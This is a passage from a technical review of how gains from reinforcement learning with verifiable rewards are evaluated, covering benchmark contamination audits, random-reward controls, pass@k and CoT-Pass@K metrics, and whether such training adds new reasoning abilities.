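| 2. Rerun the base model with its best prompt | The starting score was too low | The base model comes close to the trained one | Whether the better answers come from recall or reasoning |
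| 3. Test on new questions | The model recalls test answers | The gain appears only on old questions of similar difficulty | Habits that also help on new questions |
| 4. Audit for leaked questions | The model recalls test answers | The gain comes mainly from questions the base model can recite | Reworded copies, and answers memorized without the question |
| 5. Train with random and format rewards | The gain doesn't depend on correct answers | A control gains nearly as much | Two runs that reach the same score in different ways |
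| 6. Repeat with several seeds | One run was lucky | The average gain is small, or the control runs often match it | Faults that every run shares |
| 7. Repeat on another model family | The gain depends on a peculiarity of one family | The other family doesn't improve | Why the families differ |

### Checks on the existing models

Re-scoring needs no graphics processor, and it is worth doing even when the original extractor looks sensible. Lyu found that when different public extractors were applied to the same responses, the largest and smallest gains for the same two models, test and prompt differed by a median of 15 points.

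Counting the responses that contain no answer also helps, because a model can score higher just by attempting more questions. Tu and colleagues compared accuracy on the factual questions that both models attempted. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the shared questions, the trained model was slightly less accurate (10.0% versus 12.5%). DeepSeek's much larger models showed a real improvement, from 27.5% to 34.6%, and left fewer questions unanswered.

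To compare a base model with its trained version, the evaluator should choose each model's best prompt from the same set, using questions outside the test set. Both models should also run with the same temperature, length limit and number of attempts. When Tu and colleagues re-evaluated published models under matched settings, Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a reported 46.7% on AIME 2024 to 30.9%, while DAPO-Qwen-32B rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. They estimate that the seed and sampling settings alone can change an AIME score by three to five points.

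New questions should be as difficult as those in the old test and newer than the data used for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A program can generate as many as the evaluator needs, as with RandomCalculation, but generated questions usually cover a narrow skill. A gain on new questions can't come from recalling their answers, but it could still come from a change in the model's habits, since random rewards also raised some OLMo models' accuracy on newly generated word problems.

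A leakage audit should test the base model, because later training can hide its ability to recite questions. If the training data are public, the audit should also search the reinforcement-learning data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement-learning data. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that training. The paper attributes the increase to training on the test puzzles, which is likely, though the score alone can't confirm it.

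### Checks that need new training runs

The control runs should use the same starting model, questions, prompt, algorithm and number of steps as the main run, and differ only in the reward. The format control shows how much the model gains from learning to finish and box an answer. The random control shows how much it gains when the reward carries no information about its responses. If the main run ends with a score well above both, correct rewards probably contributed to the gain.

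One control run is rarely enough. Of the 32 random-reward runs that Mao and colleagues started from the last OLMo 2 mid-training checkpoint, three gained more than 10 points. At that rate, three runs have only about a one-in-four chance of including such a gain, and a 90% chance takes 24 runs. Tu and colleagues ask for at least three seeds with confidence intervals, which may be enough for stable training with correct rewards but is too few for a control whose results vary this much.

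Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on diverse models. If a method helps Qwen but not Llama, the Qwen gain may still be real, but the method is less general than it seemed. Llama may also have failed because the prompt was unfamiliar or the answer extractor was too strict, so the first two checks apply to Llama too.

### A worked example

Training with ground-truth rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 78.5%, a gain of 29.1 points. Training with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, 7.7 fewer. Shao and colleagues also tried five prompts on the untrained model, and the best, Latin filler text, raised its score to 68.8%. The gain from ground-truth rewards is 9.7 points when measured from that score.

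The effects of random rewards and of the prompt are 74% and 67% as large as the gain, but they can't be separate parts of it, because they add up to 40.8 points and the whole gain is 29.1. They probably overlap. Suppose the untrained model repeats itself on an easy question until it runs out of space. A different prompt might stop the repetition, and so might training with either reward. Both effects would then include the improvement on that question.

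Subtracting the scores also shows only the net change. The untrained model with the filler prompt answered 344 questions correctly, and the trained model answered about 392. The trained model might have gained 48 questions and lost none, or gained 100 and lost 52. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model did not, as well as the final score.

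The 9.7-point figure also compares scores from two different prompts. With the filler prompt, training would have added 16.2 points if the trained model scored 85%, but only 1.2 points if it scored 70%.

These subtractions show that a prompt or random rewards could produce most of the improvement without any correct answers, so not all of the 29.1 points can count as evidence of new skill. They don't measure how much of the ground-truth run's gain came from better reasoning. Since the model could recite about half of MATH-500, better tests of that are AIME 2025 and RandomCalculation. Correct rewards kept a clear lead over random ones on both.

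### Do correct rewards add new abilities?

A gain that passes all seven checks could still come from the model using existing skills more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for new abilities by comparing base and trained models over as many as 1,024 attempts per question, with the same prompt and sampling settings for both models in each pair. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

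In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table compares the base model with the same model after 450 training steps.

| Test | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, trained | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, training problems | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, held-out problems | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
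| MATH-500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Pass@256 on MATH-500 drops by only four questions, and the trained model had been slightly ahead of the base model after 150 steps. The drop on the 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems is about 43 problems, which is harder to dismiss.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, a Qwen2.5-7B model from the SimpleRL-Zoo project solved 19 problems at least once, and the base model solved all of those and four more. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. However, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

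### What pass@k can and can't establish

Pass@k counts lucky guesses and memorized answers as successes. Guessing is a particular risk on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once.

Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand to see whether guessing could explain their result. Of the hardest problems the base model solved, it gave at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 from GSM8K and five of six from AIME 2024. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing is therefore probably not the main explanation, although the hand checks covered few problems and can't detect recall.

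A failure is even less conclusive. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,$$

where *p* is the chance of success on each try. If a model fails 256 times, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 1.2%. Pass@k can show that a base model reaches an answer within a given number of tries, but never that the answer is beyond it.

There is also no sharp line between greater reliability and new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the model gets each step right 60% of the time. It will complete all 20 about once in 27,000 tries, so it will almost certainly fail at pass@256. If training raises each step's success rate to 90%, the model will solve the problem 12% of the time without having learned a new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers this kind of explanation for problems that become solvable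 after RLVR, based on experiments with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k flatters base models by accepting right answers with faulty reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are both correct. If *D* of *n* sampled responses meet this standard, the measure is

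$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\binom{n-D}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

Suppose 20 of 1,024 responses have the right answer, but only two of those 20 have sound reasoning. Ordinary pass@64 would be about 73%, while CoT-Pass@64 would be about 12%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@K, as usual, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The benefit was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model soon found solutions with sound reasoning, and there was no benefit on MinervaMath.

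The result depends on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times and checked some of the difficult cases by hand. Mistaken approvals can't easily explain the gap, because they would probably help the base model at large *K*, where one approved solution is enough. But the judge could have put the base model at a disadvantage if it tended to reject correct solutions that were brief or untidy. A blind comparison by mathematicians of a sample of both models' solutions would help rule this out.

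They also offer a mathematical argument. Let *q* be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. For large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{sound}]=\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{faulty}]=-\frac{q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *q* is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, these are about +1.00 and −0.43. A reward for correct answers therefore favors sound reasoning on average, even though the checker never reads the reasoning. The argument explains why sound reasoning becomes more common on the training questions, but not how a model could learn reasoning that it never produces. Wen and colleagues also say that it doesn't guarantee improvement on other questions.

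### Longer training and newly solved problems

Another reply is that most studies stop training too soon. According to Tu and colleagues, the ProRL project trained for much longer, with a KL penalty and periodic resets, and reported solutions that sampling from the base model did not produce. The largest gains came where the base model had performed poorly. Wen and colleagues note that ProRL also reported some loss in pass@K. When Tu and colleagues re-evaluated the ProRL model, it scored 45.6% on AIME 2024 (48.1% reported) and 33.9% on AIME 2025 (33.3% reported). These results largely confirm the reported accuracy, but they don't establish which solutions the base model could not produce.

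Longer training can also lower pass@k. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on MinervaMath and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They attribute the drop to which problems produce the updates. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, and its true success rate is also one in eight, its pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training can make the model more consistent on that problem but can hardly raise its pass@256. The training also concentrates probability on fewer kinds of solution, which can make the model lose rare successes on other problems.

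A falling average can hide new successes. During training, the model began to solve some problems that it had never solved in 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Some of this change is probably chance, and sampling the base model a second time would show how much.

In a second experiment, which provides stronger evidence, Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong. Its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. With no correct solutions to reinforce, the updates presumably worked by making the model's usual wrong answers less likely. Standard GRPO ignores such problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to learning new reasoning, and argues that these problems need some outside structure before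 rewards can help.

### Agents and unfamiliar tasks

Models that use tools may have more room to gain new abilities. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They gave each model 64 attempts at 100 questions of each type, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

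| Task | Solved by base model | Solved by trained model | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 sample, no search tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do on the sequential questions. But the result there was five gains and one loss, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The two search tasks together give ten gains and two losses, which would occur about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence of some expansion, but there is only weak evidence of a special benefit on sequential questions. Their analysis suggests that training mainly shifted the model toward strategies it already had, and improved how it used the information it found.

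*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found something similar in models that work through the command line. It used another model to record which of 60 basic skills appeared in each attempt. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare, and skills that had appeared together usually still did (a correlation of 0.83). The choice of skills for a given task changed much more (a correlation of 0.27).

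Transfer is weaker when a task needs an operation the model hasn't practiced. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models trained to build search trees from single numbers gained little on trees of points in space, which require splitting along a chosen dimension. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) used synthetic tasks that reveal the model's strategy, and found that RLVR's benefits collapsed on problems unlike those in training.

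In the 2026 results, trained models sometimes solve problems that their base models failed in hundreds of attempts, which casts doubt on the strongest version of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Most of these successes look like existing skills applied more reliably or combined better. None of these studies shows standard RLVR teaching a model an operation it previously could not perform at all.

### Random-reward controls in practice

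*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, has the clearest example of a random-reward control in a model release. The team removed overlaps between its evaluation questions and its training data, then trained the base model on mathematics with random rewards. They reasoned that if the model had memorized the test questions, this training should bring out the answers. Scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark, which the team takes as evidence that the filtering worked.

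That evidence is weaker than it looks, because OLMo 2 had many MATH-500 questions in its training data and random rewards still didn't improve its score on them. An increase wouldn't have proved contamination, since random rewards also helped a late OLMo 3 checkpoint on newly written problems. The control also couldn't have detected the ZebraLogic puzzles, which entered the training data through a different dataset at a later stage.

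The random-reward control is more useful for interpreting the gains from correct rewards. In the same setup, correct rewards raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on AIME 2024 and 2025. Since random rewards did not, the improvement is unlikely to come from habits that any GRPO run would strengthen. The team also says that training pushed the model beyond its initial capabilities, but 32 attempts are too few to establish that, because base models often catch up only when given more attempts.

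Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for RLVR papers that doesn't include a random-reward control. It has three parts:

1. Compare the base and trained models with the same number of attempts, plot accuracy against that number, and report the variation across at least three seeds.
2. Report how often each model declines to answer, how accurate both are on the questions they both attempt, and how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. If a language model judges the answers, repeat the scoring with different judging prompts.
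3. Check every benchmark for leaked questions, and include at least one test that shows no sign of them.

These requirements cover most of what an evaluator can do without further training, and meeting them would have exposed many of the problems with early Qwen results. But a paper could meet them all without testing whether its gains depend on correct rewards. Authors who claim that a new reward improves reasoning should also train with random and format rewards, and repeat the comparison on a model outside the Qwen family.
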